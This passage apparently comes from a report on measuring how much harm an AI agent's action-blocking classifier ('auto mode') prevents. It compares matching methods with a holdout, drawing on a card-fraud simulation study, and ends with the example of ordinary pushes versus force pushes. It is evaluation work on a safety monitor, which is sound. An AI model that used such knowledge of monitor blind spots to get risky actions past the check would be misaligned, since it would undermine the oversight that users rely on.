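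Tocker tested the method on 284,807 European card payments from September 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. The dataset records whether every payment was fraudulent, so he could simulate blocking some and then check whether they were fraudulent. In each of 1,000 trials, he built a simple fraud model from four characteristics and simulated blocking the 100 highest-scoring payments in half of the data.

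| Method | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten closest matches on predicted risk | 3.3 |
| Single closest match on predicted risk | 4.0 |
| Model's predictions used directly | 5.1 |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 8.8 |
| Single closest match on the chance of being blocked | 9.8 |

The last two methods do badly because the rule blocks every payment above the threshold and none below it, so no blocked payment can be compared with an allowed one that was about as likely to be blocked. Some of Tocker's figures must be wrong, because for four of the six methods he tested, the root-mean-square error is smaller than the average error, which is impossible.

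An average error of 3.3 points across the 4,000 flagged agent actions would amount to about 130 harmful actions. The holdout's standard error of 240 implies an average error of about 190, so matching looks more precise. But the holdout's estimate is right on average whatever the actions are like, whereas matching depends on the model.

Tocker measured this risk in simulations. When the model had the right form, the 95% confidence intervals from the four methods that use predicted risk contained the true value 91% to 96% of the time. When fraud depended on the square of one characteristic, which the model didn't allow for, they contained it only 72% to 76% of the time. Ten times as many cases reduced the average error of the ten-match method only from 3.8 to 3.0 points, whereas chance error alone would have fallen by more than two-thirds.

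On the card data, the intervals contained the true value 95% to 100% of the time, but that test was easier than real use because Tocker added random noise to the blocking scores. The noise acted as a small holdout, since it let some risky payments through by chance, and these could serve as matches for the blocked ones.

Many agent actions have no close match. Auto mode normally allows an ordinary push, which adds work to a shared repository, and blocks a force push, which can overwrite what colleagues have already saved there. A model trained on allowed actions, including thousands of harmless pushes, might predict that force pushes are harmless too. Users have specifically approved most of the few force pushes that run, presumably because they knew nothing would be lost.
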